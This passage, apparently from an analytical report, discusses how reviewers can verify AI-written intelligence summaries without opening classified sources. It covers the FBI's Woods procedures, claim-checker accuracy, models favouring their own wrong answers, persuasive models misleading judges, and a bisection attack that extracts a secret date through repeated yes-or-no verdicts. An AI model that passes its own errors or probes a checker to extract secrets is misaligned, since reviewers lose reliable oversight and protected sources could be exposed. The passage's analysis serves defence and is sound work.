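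Comparing a claim with evidence also takes judgment. *NewsBench* (2026) had experts judge claims in AI-written news reports and found fairly low agreement between them, so senior experts had to settle the final labels. The experts had written down their reasons, so the researchers could see why their judgments differed. A checker should also write down their reasons when a claim is not clearly right or wrong.

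### What the checker should sign

Suppose a checker examines a ten-claim draft about Unit X. A useful statement to the reviewer might read:

> I checked claims 1 to 8 of Draft 3, dated 6 May, each against the cited report. I had no part in writing the draft. I opened A-1147 in full and the text and image of B-302. Claim 2 refers to "missiles", but A-1147 supports only "covered trucks". I did not check claims 9 and 10 because the originator has not yet given me access to the cited report. I did not search for contrary reporting.

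The reviewer knows from this to change claim 2, treat claims 9 and 10 as unverified, and not assume the draft is complete. The draft number matters because a drafter may add a sentence after the check. If "covered trucks" is too sensitive to share with this reviewer, the checker can write only that A-1147 does not support "missiles", which is still enough to prevent the error.

A checker who writes only "reviewed" may have done the same work, or may have opened both reports but looked up only two claims, or may have read the draft for style without opening either report. The reviewer can't tell which, and a busy checker has little reason to do the longest of these checks.

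### The FBI's Woods procedures

The best public evidence on such checks comes from the FBI. Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), the bureau can secretly search or wiretap suspected agents of foreign powers if a special court approves. Only the government appears before the court, and the judges rely on its declaration that the facts in an application are sound. They can ask questions, but otherwise they are in much the same position as a reviewer who cannot open the sources.

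In November 2000 the court raised concerns about errors in 75 applications. The FBI responded in 2001 with the Woods procedures, which are meant to make every application "scrupulously accurate". The agent in charge of the case compiles a Woods file, with a document to support each factual assertion in the application, and signs a form. A supervisor reviews the file and signs the same form. If the court's questions lead to changes in the text, the new wording needs support too.

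The procedures include a delegated check for facts that are too restricted for the file. An official at FBI headquarters verifies those facts under penalty of perjury, according to DOJ OIG's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Execution of Its Woods Procedures* (2021). (DOJ OIG is the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, its internal watchdog.)

A special rule for confidential informants requires the agent who handles the informant, or another authorized person with access to the informant's file, to confirm that the application describes the informant's background and reliability accurately. This checks the source descriptor, which a reader otherwise has to take on trust.

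Skipping this check can cause serious harm. The FBI relied on reports from Christopher Steele, a former British intelligence officer, when it applied to monitor a US citizen during its investigation of Russian links to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. The agents did not have Steele's handling agent approve their description of him. DOJ OIG found that the description overstated how much of Steele's earlier information the FBI had corroborated. The handling agent later said he would not have approved it.

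### What the auditors found in 29 applications

After finding serious errors in all four applications in that case, the inspector general, Michael Horowitz, had auditors test whether the problem was more widespread. They visited eight FBI field offices and chose 29 of the more than 700 applications those offices had submitted over five years. They compared the assertions in each application with its Woods file, but did not look for support elsewhere or for relevant facts the application had left out.

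*Management Advisory Memorandum for the Director of the Federal Bureau of Investigation* (Horowitz, 2020) reported the first results. The FBI could not produce the original Woods file for four applications and did not know whether three of those files had ever existed. The auditors found problems in all 25 of the other applications, with an average of about 20 per application and a high of about 65. Many of the files also lacked the required confirmation about informants.

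The FBI and the Justice Department's National Security Division then examined the 29 applications themselves and reported 209 errors to the court. They judged four of these material, meaning capable of influencing the court's decision, and concluded that none had invalidated an approval. In another 209 instances, the Woods file lacked adequate support for an assertion, but the FBI later found that support in its other records. The check had still failed in those cases, because the file was supposed to contain the evidence.

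The FBI also inventoried its Woods files, and DOJ OIG counted at least 183 missing or incomplete out of more than 7,000. Some agents had "cannibalized" a file for a renewal application by removing documents that the new text no longer needed, which left the earlier application without its evidence. A delegated check could lose its evidence in the same way if the agency doesn't keep a separate record for each draft.

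### How serious the errors were

A summarizing model could very easily make one of the four material errors. An application stated that the target had expressed support for an organization, but the evidence showed that the target had made the remarks to provoke a reaction from law enforcement. Another application named a group that the target supported, when the evidence indicated support for a cause. The other two errors concerned the date a target had used a financial account and a missing statement about an informant's reliability.

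The FBI and the department classed the remaining 205 errors as non-material:

| Type of error | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Differs from the source document | 93 | The target was returning from a different continent, not from the country of concern |
| Wrong date | 42 | Somebody reviewed records in July 2015, not November |
| Typing error | 38 | "will be ready" for "I'll be ready" |
| No supporting document found | 17 | The file did not show that an informant's information came from the target's relative |
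| Wrong source named | 15 | Information from an informant appeared as a finding from social media |

In public, the FBI stressed how few errors were material and gave misspellings and slightly wrong dates as examples of the rest. DOJ OIG objected that most of the non-material errors were not of those kinds, and that such statements seemed to show a tolerance for error. The FBI accepted all the recommendations but rejected this criticism, saying it had discussed materiality because the court had ordered it to.

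The FBI's position has some merit. It counted about 2,651 factual assertions in the first 14 applications it re-examined and found 64 errors, a rate of 2.4%. One field office complained that pursuing "picture perfect Woods binders" diverted effort from the facts that mattered. An agency with few cleared checkers would also have to set priorities, but the people who set them are often the ones who wrote the text. FBI field staff initially denied 30 errors that the National Security Division later confirmed, and one office dismissed a material omission as "subjective".

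The auditors did not choose the 29 applications at random, so the 2.4% is not an estimate for the whole FBI. It also comes from agents who knew their own cases, unlike a drafter who edits a model's summary without opening the reports.

### Why two signatures were not enough

The supervisors were supposed to confirm that the file supported every assertion. DOJ OIG generally found no evidence of their review except a signature on the form, so it could not tell how thorough they had been. The number of errors suggests that many had not been thorough. DOJ OIG also pointed to confirmation bias, since people who know a case well may believe a statement has support without checking. It recommended better evidence of the supervisor's review and asked the FBI to consider having someone independent verify the file.

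Lawyers from the FBI and the National Security Division already checked a small number of applications each year, after the court had approved them. They recorded about 390 problems in 42 applications from the same eight offices. Horowitz noted that field offices knew in advance which applications the lawyers would examine and had time to gather missing documents. Nobody at FBI headquarters used the results to judge whether the Woods procedures were working.

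Relying on people to report their own lapses is also unwise. GAO (2026) examined the FBI's rules for assessments, a type of early inquiry, and found that the bureau depends on staff to report their own violations. The FBI acknowledged that this probably produces an undercount.

### Changes since the audit

In July 2021 the FBI began to require a separate Woods file for each application, kept electronically unless something such as a higher classification prevents it. Agents must now identify each factual assertion that needs support, for example by numbering it, and a Justice Department lawyer confirms that they have not missed any. The agent on the case now usually vouches for the application in court, instead of a headquarters official who typically lacked detailed knowledge of the case. The National Security Division also stopped giving notice of which applications it would check and began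 to look for material omissions, which the Woods procedures do not cover.

DOJ OIG closed five of its ten recommendations when it published the audit, but not the one on supervisors. The FBI had described new duties for supervisors, but DOJ OIG replied that supervisors still recorded their review simply by signing the form. The FBI said its Office of Internal Auditing would study how to add independent verification.

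The *Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2024) went further by requiring applications to include a sworn statement of the facts. The applicant must also certify that, to the best of their knowledge, government lawyers have received all information that might reasonably call the application's accuracy into question. This addresses completeness, at least for information the applicant knows about. The statement about Unit X would be more informative to the reviewer if it included a similar line, such as "I know of no reporting that contradicts these claims."

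Reforms of this kind can work. DOJ OIG (2025) found that improper FBI searches of a surveillance database fell substantially after a series of changes, including new oversight. But searching a database is a different procedure from applying for surveillance, and no public audit seems to have repeated the test of the 29 applications. Oversight has also weakened. FBI director Kash Patel closed the Office of Internal Auditing, according to The Independent's *FBI closes unit that watched for misuse of national security surveillance*. A news report of the closure appeared on 20 May 2025, according to EPIC's *FBI Director Kash Patel Abruptly Closes Internal Watchdog Office Overseeing Surveillance Compliance* (2025). CNN has since reported mass departures from the National Security Division, which checks the accuracy of applications.

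### How many claims to check

A checker who has an hour and a draft with 40 claims may have to choose a sample. If D of N claims are false and the checker picks n at random, the chance of missing every false one is

C(N − D, n) / C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With 4 false claims among 40 and a check of 10, this is C(36, 10) / C(40, 10), or about 30%.

| False claims among 40 | Check of 10 misses them all | Check of 20 misses them all |
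|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 50% |
| 4 | 30% | 5% |
| 9 | 5% | Under 0.1% |

Checking a small sample of claims works well for exposing a draft with many errors but can easily miss a single one. If one of 40 claims is false, a checker who examines 10 has only a 25% chance of finding it, and would have to examine 38 to have a 95% chance. In the false report about the Chinese ship, the claim about the cargo may have been the only one that mattered.

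These figures hold only if the checker recognizes every false claim in the sample. If the checker notices each one only 80% of the time, the chance of finding none of the four false claims in a check of 10 rises from 30% to 40%. Errors in longer texts are even harder to catch this way. The first 14 FBI applications had about 190 assertions and 5 errors each, and a checker who sampled 20 assertions at random would miss all five errors about 57% of the time.

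The checker should therefore examine every claim on which the decision depends and sample randomly only from the rest. An error in the sample is a reason to check everything, since one false claim in a sample of 10 suggests about four in the whole draft. The drafter shouldn't choose the sample or know in advance which claims are in it. The FBI's local lawyers used to choose which applications they would review, but headquarters now chooses for them.

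### Whose passages the checker reads

The quickest way to run a delegated check is for the drafter, or the model, to highlight a passage for each claim, so that the checker reads 40 short passages instead of a dozen long reports. But this catches only errors visible in the passages. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022) acknowledged that a genuine quotation can still be cherry-picked, and proposed a second system that would search for evidence against the claim. In the case of the target who praised an organization to provoke the police, a checker who saw only the highlighted remark would have passed the claim, while one who read further would probably have found the explanation.

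For important claims, the checker should read the whole report and then run a separate search for reporting that contradicts it. This takes longer and requires wider access. Reading the source before the drafter's explanation also helps, because a plausible explanation makes the checker more likely to see what they expect.

No published experiment seems to have tested reviewers who were barred from classified sources. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports the closest test, in which human judges chose between two answers to a question about a science fiction story they were not allowed to read. With only the question and the answers, they were right 60% of the time. When a language model with access to the story argued for one answer, which was the wrong one in half the trials, they were right 78% of the time. When two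 such models argued for opposite answers, the figure was 88%, close to the 89% achieved in earlier work by people who could read the text. The models could quote the story, and software marked which quotations were genuine.

This suggests that a reviewer with no access learns more from two informed people who disagree than from one who argues a case. For an important claim, an agency could ask one cleared person to defend it and another to attack it. But the experiment was easier than real intelligence work, because one of the two answers was always correct, the story contained everything needed to find it, and the judges saw verified quotations that secrecy rules might keep from a reviewer. An honest checker should also do better than the single model, which had to argue for whichever answer it was given. When another model was the judge, a more persuasive single adviser made the judge less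 accurate, so it is probably better for a checker to report findings than to argue a case.

### Admitting more people to the compartment

An agency could give the reviewer access instead of delegating the check to someone who already has it. This is best for verification, because the reviewer can then follow up any doubt personally. But every additional reader could leak the material, carelessly or on purpose, and a leak may get an informant killed.

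The risk of exposure grows with the number of people who have access. In a rough model, each person in a compartment has a 0.1% chance of exposing its contents in a given year, independently of the others. With 20 people, the chance of at least one exposure is about 2.0%. Adding one checker raises it to 2.1%. Admitting 30 reviewers who occasionally need the material would instead raise it to 4.9%. The 0.1% is invented, but for any small figure, one shared checker adds about a thirtieth as much risk as 30 reviewers.

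The model leaves out the risk that a checker who serves many reviewers may need access to many compartments, and a single disloyal checker could then expose all of them. Agencies separate compartments largely to prevent that. Assigning a different checker to each compartment would limit the damage, but no checker could then compare reports across compartments, which is often how contradictions are found. A checker who has spent years in one compartment may also share the assumptions of the people who work there. Checking also takes time. At five minutes a claim, 40 claims take more than three hours.

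Congress has shown that wider access is possible even for very sensitive material. The 2024 law requires the surveillance court to designate attorneys who will review applications that target Americans and give the judge a written analysis of their weaknesses. It also entitles 12 congressional leaders and senior committee members to attend the court's proceedings or send up to two staff members each. The provision on attorneys does not mention the Woods file. The attorneys can recommend that the government supply more information, but if they see only the application, they can test its reasoning and not whether the documents in that file support its factual claims.

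For routine summaries, I think using a shared checker who is independent of the drafter is usually better than giving the reviewer access. Giving the reviewer access makes the most sense when the reviewer has expertise the checker lacks, as Brian Jones's staff did in 2002. The agency can then grant access to one report instead of the whole compartment, and withhold the source's identity. The US classification order requires a determination that the recipient needs the information for a lawful government function, and checking a claim before officers board a ship seems to qualify.

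## Excerpts, machine verdicts and other partial evidence

An agency that won't let a reviewer read a report can still release a version rewritten without the secrets, a few sentences copied from the original, or the output of a program that reveals only whether the report supports a claim.

### Who writes a tearline and what it leaves out

A tearline is a version of a report written for a wider audience, and it should have a lower classification than the original where possible. Aftergood (2012) explains in *DNI Directive Promotes Use of “Tearline” Documents* that the name comes from the idea of tearing off the shareable part of a document. ODNI's Directive 209, *Tearline Production and Dissemination*, makes the originator responsible for the tearline. It must give the substance of the report and stay consistent with it, but it may leave out anything that identifies the source, along with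 compartmented information, covert action, counterintelligence and material from sensitive foreign partners.

If an originator-controlled report contains threat information, the originator must normally issue a tearline with it. Finished assessments that draw on several kinds of intelligence are exempt, but a reader's agency can still request a tearline for one. The originator generally has seven days to answer a routine request and 24 hours when a threat to the United States or its people is imminent. It must justify a refusal, and the requester can appeal to the head of the originating agency.

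Directive 208, ODNI's *Maximizing the Utility of Analytic Products*, requires a tearline, a version of a report with the sensitive details removed, to match the original's facts, judgments, confidence levels and words for probability. A "likely" in the original can't become "certainly" in the tearline. Under the directive, analysts should also use the least classified report when several contain similar information of similar credibility. If the drafter does this, the reviewer may not need an excerpt.

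Some tearlines also describe the source's credibility. When an agency passes on an unevaluated threat against a specific American person or place, it must label the source "potentially credible" if it has a basis for that judgment, and "undetermined" if it knows too little. ODNI defines no label for a source the agency distrusts. But agencies must tell a tearline's recipients when their view of the source changes. Readers of the Iraq reporting often weren't told about such changes.

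### How an accurate excerpt can mislead

Suppose a report contains this passage:

> A driver told the source that trucks from Unit X carried missiles out of the base on 3 May. The source did not see the load. A guard at the gate said the trucks carried tents.

The originator fears that mentioning the driver and the guard could lead an enemy to the source, so it releases only "Unit X reportedly moved missiles out of its base on 3 May." A reviewer who compares this with the model's claim that Unit X moved missiles will find a good match, apart from the missing "reportedly". The reviewer won't learn that the source heard the story second-hand or that a witness contradicted it.

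The originator could have protected both people by writing that the information was second-hand and that another account conflicted with it. The consistency rule arguably requires this, but a reviewer who sees only the tearline can't tell whether the originator followed the rule.

Copying sentences word for word avoids rewriting errors, but somebody still has to choose the sentences. If the drafter asks for "the passage that supports claim 2", the originator will probably send the sentence about the driver. It is better to ask for everything in the report about Unit X's movements in early May, and to ask whether any withheld text weakens the claim, which the originator can answer with yes or no. Finding contrary evidence in other reports would still require a separate search.

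Directive 209 also lets the requester propose wording for the originator to approve. This saves time, but the requester could submit the model's own sentence. If the originator checks it mainly for secrets, the reviewer will be given the model's claim as evidence for that same claim. The released text should state who wrote it and whether the originator compared it with the source report.

### When a model writes the excerpt too

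Directive 209 dates from September 2012, according to FAS, long before agencies had language models that could draft tearlines. Agencies now have a reason to use such models, since sanitizing reports by hand is slow. Lawfare quotes Avril Haines, then director of national intelligence, as saying that agencies were experimenting with AI to identify records for declassification. It also describes how AI could propose redactions for a human to review.

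A program that only deletes words can change a report's meaning, for example by deleting "possibly", but one that rewrites the report can also add material. Solopova, Havlytskyi and colleagues (2026), in *GeopoliticalQA*, gave six open models the relevant passages from public geopolitical and intelligence reports and asked questions about them. Even the best model gave flawed answers to 28% of factual questions, 47% of questions that required inference and 70% of questions about risks. The models were fairly small or old, and many of the flaws were minor, but the higher rate on questions about risks is a reason for caution with tearlines about threats.

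A machine-written text can also look more complete than it is. *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* (Kumar, 2026) compared disaster reports that models wrote from social media posts with reports by humanitarian organizations. For one cyclone, the best set of machine reports covered the expected topics about as well as the human ones. But across three disasters, machine reports contained only 5% to 11% of the official figures published the same day, mostly because the posts didn't include those figures. The machine reports were also less likely to give their date, issuing organization and authority, which a reviewer would need to trace an excerpt.

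If the same model writes the summary and the excerpt, it may misread the same sentence twice. The reviewer would then see "missiles" in both texts and take the match as confirmation. It is safer for ordinary software to copy the sentences and for a person with access to approve the cuts.

### How a machine verdict works

A machine verdict reveals less than an excerpt does. The reviewer's system sends a claim and the cited report's number to a program on the network that holds the report. The program finds the relevant passages, compares them with the claim and returns one of three answers. The passages and the program's reasoning stay on that network, where an auditor with access can examine them later.

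| Verdict | What it should mean | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | The report makes the claim | The claim reuses the report's words but changes their meaning |
| Contradicted | The report conflicts with the claim | The program confused two units or dates |
| Not found | The report neither makes nor denies the claim | The citation has the wrong report number, or the program missed the passage |

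Report A-1147 mentions only covered trucks, so the correct verdict on "Unit X moved missiles" is "not found". The reviewer then knows to question the word "missiles" without learning about the trucks.

Even people find these distinctions hard. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026), people labelled sentences as supported, contradicted, not mentioned or supplementary. After two rounds of training, individual accuracy was about 77%, rising to 89% when two people agreed. Many automatic tests combine "contradicted" and "not found" into "not supported", so a good score on them doesn't show that a program can tell the two apart.

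The program also needs every source behind a claim at once. If it checked the three documents in the industrial valves example separately, it could correctly return "not found" for each, even if together they supported the claim.

### How accurate the checkers are

The usual test is LLM-AggreFact, a public collection of 29,320 claims that people have labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. The standard score, balanced accuracy, averages the share of supported claims the checker passes and the share of unsupported claims it catches. Random guessing scores 50%.

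*HalluGuard* (2025) lists scores of about 77% for both general models and specialized checkers. In April 2026, *ThinknCheck* (Rao, Han and Callison-Burch) reported 78.1% for a model small enough to run on modest hardware, which would make it easier to install on an isolated network. The best score by mid-November 2026 was 79.5%, from a system described in *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) that combines three commercial models. Hobbs and Hinson founded the company that sells the system, but they released its answer to every claim so others can check the score.

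| Checker | Reported | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2025 | 77.2% |
| MiniCheck-7B | 2025 | 77.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2025 | 77.6% |
| ThinknCheck | April 2026 | 78.1% |
| nimble-v4-max | November 2026 | 79.5% |
| GauntletScore | November 2026 | 79.5% |

Mistakes in the test may partly explain why scores have risen so little. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) examined 1,749 examples from this collection and three others, and found that 6.7% had the wrong label and 9.1% were ambiguous. After they corrected or removed these, the score of OpenAI's o1 rose from 73 to 85 on a related measure. The corrected scores may be somewhat too high, because the researchers looked for wrong labels only where a model had disagreed with the label.

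The average also combines very different results for different kinds of text. GauntletScore caught 93% of the unsupported claims in a set based on Wikipedia citations, but only 33 of 57 (58%) in summaries of full-length news articles. Those summaries were mostly right but had one wrong detail, which is also the most likely kind of error in a summary of an intelligence report.

Checkers can do much worse on unfamiliar material. Rao and colleagues found that MiniCheck fell from 77.4% to 50.0% on scientific claims, no better than guessing, while ThinknCheck fell to 64.7%. Both were barely better than guessing on claims that required arithmetic, such as adding up the trucks in two convoys. ThinknCheck also tended to pass claims that repeated the document's words. Some of its errors on scientific claims involved negation or time, so it could misjudge a sentence about a missile unit that "had not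 yet moved", which involves both.

No published test seems to have measured these checkers on classified reports. The nearest evidence comes from Solopova and colleagues, who used 415 public reports from governments, think tanks and other organizations. They had GPT-5.4 rate questions and answers on a three-point scale for faithfulness to the source and five other qualities. GPT-5.4 gave the same rating as each of three human analysts 63% to 80% of the time, about as often as the analysts agreed with one another. But the study tested a model that rates answers, not a program that returns verdicts on single claims, and the analysts were the researchers and their colleagues.

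*AutoVerifier* (2026) describes a claim checker for scientific and technical intelligence that also searches for rebuttals and follow-up studies. The survey *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026) found no paper that measured whether AI-assisted intelligence leads to better decisions. An agency would therefore have to test a checker on its own reports, with cleared people supplying the correct answers.

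### What a pass or a flag is worth

Suppose a model writes 1,000 claims, and 5% of them are unsupported by the report they cite. A checker catches 80% of the unsupported claims and wrongly flags 10% of the supported ones. Of the 50 unsupported claims, it catches 40 and passes 10. Of the 950 supported claims, it flags 95 and passes 855.

The checker has therefore passed 865 claims, of which 10 are false, and flagged 135, of which 40 are false. A pass lowers the chance that a claim is false from 5% to about 1.2%, while a flag raises it to about 30%. A flag is a good reason to look at the source, but most flagged claims are true, so a reviewer who deleted them all would lose more than two true claims for every false one.

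These figures depend on the checker and on how many claims were false to begin with:

| Case | False claims at the start | Passed claim is false | Flagged claim is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 80%, wrongly flags 10% | 5% | 1.2% | 30% |
| GauntletScore: catches 77%, wrongly flags 18% | 5% | 1.4% | 18% |
| One of its models alone: catches 67%, wrongly flags 11% | 5% | 1.9% | 24% |
| Catches 80%, wrongly flags 10% | 20% | 5.3% | 67% |

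At GauntletScore's rates, someone with access would have to check about 210 of the 1,000 claims, and about 170 of those would be fine. People soon start to ignore a tool like that. Hobbs and Hinson tried to limit false alarms by counting evidence against a claim only when two of the models agree, but this missed more unsupported claims than their strictest model did alone.

Small risks also add up across claims. If 40 claims pass and each has an independent 1.2% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false is about 37%. A pass is therefore not enough for a claim that the whole decision depends on, such as the cargo of the Chinese ship.

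### Errors shared with the model that wrote the text

The arithmetic assumes that the checker catches this model's errors as often as it catches errors in general. It may catch fewer, because a model that misreads a sentence when writing a summary can misread it again when checking the summary.

Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, had six models judge wrong answers to questions about medical images. Every model was more likely to accept its own wrong answers than those of the other models, with odds 2.3 to 8.5 times as high. At those odds, a model that accepted half of the others' wrong answers would accept about 70% to 90% of its own. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, found a similar bias among 37 models on problems in mathematics, logic and general knowledge. Checking worked best when the checker came from a different model family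 than the model it was checking. If shared errors cut the catch rate in the worked example from 80% to 50%, the chance that a passed claim is false would rise from 1.2% to 2.8%.

Using another company's model helps, but perhaps less than it seems. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models shared more errors when they came from the same developer, and also when they were more accurate. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that leading models shared errors about as much whether they came from the same company or different ones. The models they tested from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were 91% to 93% accurate at choosing the better of two answers, but all made the same error 7.7 times as often as chance would predict. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.56, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Using a different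 type of program doesn't solve the problem either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and "decision models", which return probabilities instead of text, went wrong in the same places.

If two checkers each miss 20% of false claims and their misses are independent, 4% of false claims get past both (0.2 × 0.2). If their misses have a correlation of 0.56, about 13% get past both (0.04 + 0.56 × 0.2 × 0.8). A second checker still helps, but an agency that assumed independence would expect less than a third of the errors that actually get through.

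Changing the question may help more than adding another model. Jin and colleagues found that hiding the proposed answer was not enough, because models that solved the problem afresh repeated the original error 79% of the time. It worked better to have the model identify the one detail that would separate the answer from an alternative, look for that detail without seeing either answer, and only then decide. This reduced wrong acceptances by 14.6 percentage points compared with the best method that worked without the proposed answer. For Unit X, the first question would be "What does the report say was on the trucks?", and the program would then compare the reply with "missiles". Nobody seems to have tested this on intelligence reports, and images differ enough from text that an agency should test it before relying on it.

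### What repeated questions reveal

A series of verdicts can reveal a secret even if each one reveals very little. Suppose a report gives the date in May when an informant met an officer. A user can submit the claim that they met between 1 and 16 May, then keep halving the range of possible dates. If the program answers correctly, five claims are enough to find the date, because five yes-or-no answers can distinguish 32 possibilities. Ten answers can identify one village among 1,000. If the program sometimes errs, the user can still find the secret by submitting more claims.

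Retrieval systems leak in a similar way, and defenses lag behind. Xu and colleagues count 31 attack papers but only 2 defense papers on attacks that cover many unknown queries or records rather than a known target. Some of those attacks plant false documents rather than extract secrets.

An agency can reduce the risk by accepting only claims from a registered draft, limiting the number of checks per report and watching for series of similar claims. These limits also protect accuracy. If a drafter keeps rewording a false claim, and each version has an independent 20% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of five versions passes is 67%. The reviewer should therefore see how many versions failed before one passed.

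### Hashes and attested hardware

A reviewer who receives a verdict may also wonder whether the program read the right report, or ran at all. A cryptographic hash, a short string calculated from a file, resolves part of this doubt. Changing even one comma in the file produces a completely different hash. If the system records a hash of A-1147 when the model reads it, and the checker later calculates the same hash, the model and the checker almost certainly read the same text. A mismatch means the file changed, perhaps because the originator corrected it.

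An unchanged file can still contain errors. Hobbs and Hinson published the hash of their test file, and it matched the one listed by the site that distributes the file. The match shows that they used the standard version, but Seo and colleagues found errors in a sample of the same collection.

A hash also can't show that a report is still valid, because an agency can recall a report without altering it. An ODNI policy memorandum requires agencies to be able to identify quickly which of their products rely on a revised or recalled report. It also calls for linking the revision or recall notice electronically to the original report whenever possible. A checker should look for such a notice each time, as well as comparing hashes.

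Hashes can leak information too. Anyone who has the hash of a short, predictable sentence can hash guesses until one matches. Hashing the whole report makes this much harder, and adding a long, secret random value before hashing prevents it.

Attested hardware can show which program produced a verdict. A special processor hashes the software it loads and signs a statement containing the hash, using a key built into the chip. The reviewer's computer can check the signature and compare the hash with that of the approved checker. If the signed statement also includes the verdict and the hashes of the claim and the report, it shows that the program ran on those inputs and returned that verdict, so the drafter could not simply have typed "supported".

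For a language model, the approved software has to include the model and its instructions. A checker such as GauntletScore would be hard to attest in its present form, because it sends claims to commercial models that their owners can change or withdraw. Its developers plan to replace these models with ones they host themselves. Attestation also relies on the chip's maker to protect its keys and on the hardware having no exploitable flaws.

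Even if all of this works, it proves only that an approved program compared a particular claim with an unchanged report, not that the report is true. A faithful summary of Curveball's fabricated reports about Iraqi biological weapons would have passed.

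## Obtaining the original before a decision is due

A reviewer who needs more than an excerpt or a verdict can try to get the report itself. For American intelligence, the main rules come from Directive 501, which FAS lists with a date of January 2009 and no amendments. A disputed request can take weeks, so a reviewer with 30 minutes depends mostly on people who already have access.

### Discovery and retrieval

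*Improving Protection While Expanding Access* explains that the directive distinguishes discovery (learning that information exists) from retrieval (getting its contents). If the reviewer of the Unit X assessment searches for report A-1147 and finds its number and date in an index, that is discovery, while reading the report's information about missiles would be retrieval.

The reviewer has to ask for the source's contents. According to *Information Sharing and Audit Data*, intelligence staff have a "responsibility to discover" information that could help their work and a "responsibility to request" what they find. A reviewer who asks to see a source is therefore doing what the policy expects, even if the drafter finds it tiresome.

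Agencies built a shared index, the Library of National Intelligence, to make intelligence products easier to find. By about 2010 it held more than three million products, and a single search covered 99% of its product lines. Users had previously needed more than 50 websites. But the library holds finished analysis that agencies have already distributed, so an informant's original report may not be in it.

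Directive 501 calls for "all" intelligence to be discoverable by authorized staff, but guidance issued four months later allowed exemptions, as Secrecy News' *Information Sharing as a Form of Secrecy* (2009) pointed out. A reviewer whose search finds nothing can ask a member of their agency's Sensitive Review Board to look. Board members are senior staff who may normally see even exempted information, and they can request a report on a colleague's behalf. This is one of the few ways a reviewer can get a report they don't know exists, so it can help them check whether a claim is complete as well as whether it is supported.

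### Who decides, and on what grounds

ODNI's *Sensitive Review Board and Information Sharing Dispute Resolution Process* (2009) describes how a request under Directive 501 works. The reviewer writes to the steward, who represents the agency that holds the information, and copies both agencies' boards. In the request, the reviewer states their role and explains why they need the report for their work. They should also state which claim is in doubt and when the decision is due. If the steward knows that the only question is whether A-1147 mentions missiles, they may be able to answer it without releasing anything.

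On paper, the burden of justification falls more on the steward than on the reviewer. The steward must accept the reviewer's account of their need-to-know unless specific information contradicts it. To refuse, the steward must give specific facts showing that the risk of sharing significantly outweighs the need, or that sharing would break a law, a court order or guidelines approved by the attorney general.

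If the steward refuses, the reviewer's board decides whether to dispute the refusal. If it does, the two boards try to settle the dispute, perhaps by agreeing on a partial or sanitized version. If they fail, the case goes through a review group at ODNI to the director of national intelligence.

Reports marked ORCON, whose originators control further distribution, have shorter deadlines for the first answer. ODNI's *Application of Dissemination Controls* gives originators three days to review a routine request and 24 hours if someone must act on the information immediately, as in a military operation. If a refusal leads to a dispute, the slower process applies.

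| Step | Published time limit |
|---|---|
| Originator reviews a routine ORCON request | 3 days; an extension should generally not exceed 7 |
| Originator answers a time-critical ORCON request | As soon as possible, within 24 hours |
| Steward explains a refusal under Directive 501 | 10 business days |
| Reviewer's board consults the reviewer on a dispute | 5 business days |
| The two boards try to settle the dispute | 7 business days |
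| The boards send an unsettled dispute to ODNI | 3 business days |
| ODNI's review group passes it to the director | 15 business days |
| The director decides | None |

A dispute that takes the maximum time allowed under Directive 501 reaches the director after 40 business days, or eight weeks. Legal restrictions can add another ten business days. The reviewer can ask for faster treatment to prevent deaths or serious threats to national security, but the guidance then requires only "every effort" to decide quickly and sets no deadline.

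These are time limits rather than measured times, and most requests may well go faster. ODNI can require the boards to report the number, outcome and timing of requests every quarter, and those figures would be a better guide for a reviewer. Secrecy News called the dispute process "rather cumbersome" when it was new.

None of the limits helps a reviewer who has half an hour. If a threat to life is imminent and the answer must come in under eight hours, ODNI tells requesters to treat the case as an emergency, so that the agency head's emergency power of disclosure applies. In less extreme cases, the reviewer needs access arranged in advance. An originator can approve extra readers, so an agency that expects to check many claims about Unit X should request this before the first urgent draft arrives.

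### Getting to the report

The quickest place to look is the reviewer's own agency, where a colleague may already have the report. An agency that has lawfully received an ORCON report may share it internally without asking the originator again, as long as the new reader meets the usual conditions for access.

If the report belongs to a compartment, a security officer first has to confirm that the reviewer may enter it. ODNI's *Controlled Access Programs* requires agencies to record each person's admission in a database called Scattered Castles, with few exceptions. A reviewer who has already been admitted can skip the request and use a terminal that holds the report.

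That terminal may be in another room, on a network where the reviewer has no account. Taking the claim to the report is generally easier than getting a copy of the report onto the reviewer's own network. Moving a file from a more secret network to a less secret one is usually slow, because somebody has to check that it contains nothing too sensitive for its destination. Instead, the reviewer, or a colleague with access, takes the wording of the claim to the secure room, compares it with A-1147 there and brings back only the result. Notes taken in that room may themselves be classified, so the result should be as short as "A-1147 does not support 'missiles'."

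When nobody nearby can open the report, the reviewer can telephone the originator. Both need equipment approved for the material they will discuss, and an originator several time zones away may have only a duty officer on shift. Having the originator's contact details helps. ODNI's *ICD 710*, a 2009 directive, required every intelligence product to end with a point of contact. ODNI's *Classification Management and Control Markings System* (2013) replaced it and calls for officials who originally classify information to give contact details. Originators of ORCON reports must also supply their contact details for a website on a classified network.

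The published rules on requests set no times for changing rooms, transferring a file or reaching an originator by phone. An agency could measure these times by having staff fetch 20 ordinary reports and record how long each one takes. The slowest few would matter more than the average, because a reviewer with 30 minutes left cannot rely on getting a report that usually arrives in ten minutes but sometimes takes two hours.

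### Choosing what to fetch

A draft may contain more doubtful claims than the reviewer has time to check. One way to compare them is to score each claim:

score = chance that the claim is wrong × harm if it is × chance that the source settles the question

The score is the harm the reviewer can expect to prevent by checking. The scale for harm is arbitrary. An armed boarding of the wrong ship might be 100, and a wasted surveillance flight 10. Suppose the reviewer has 30 minutes and two doubtful claims.

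| | Claim A | Claim B |
|---|---|---|
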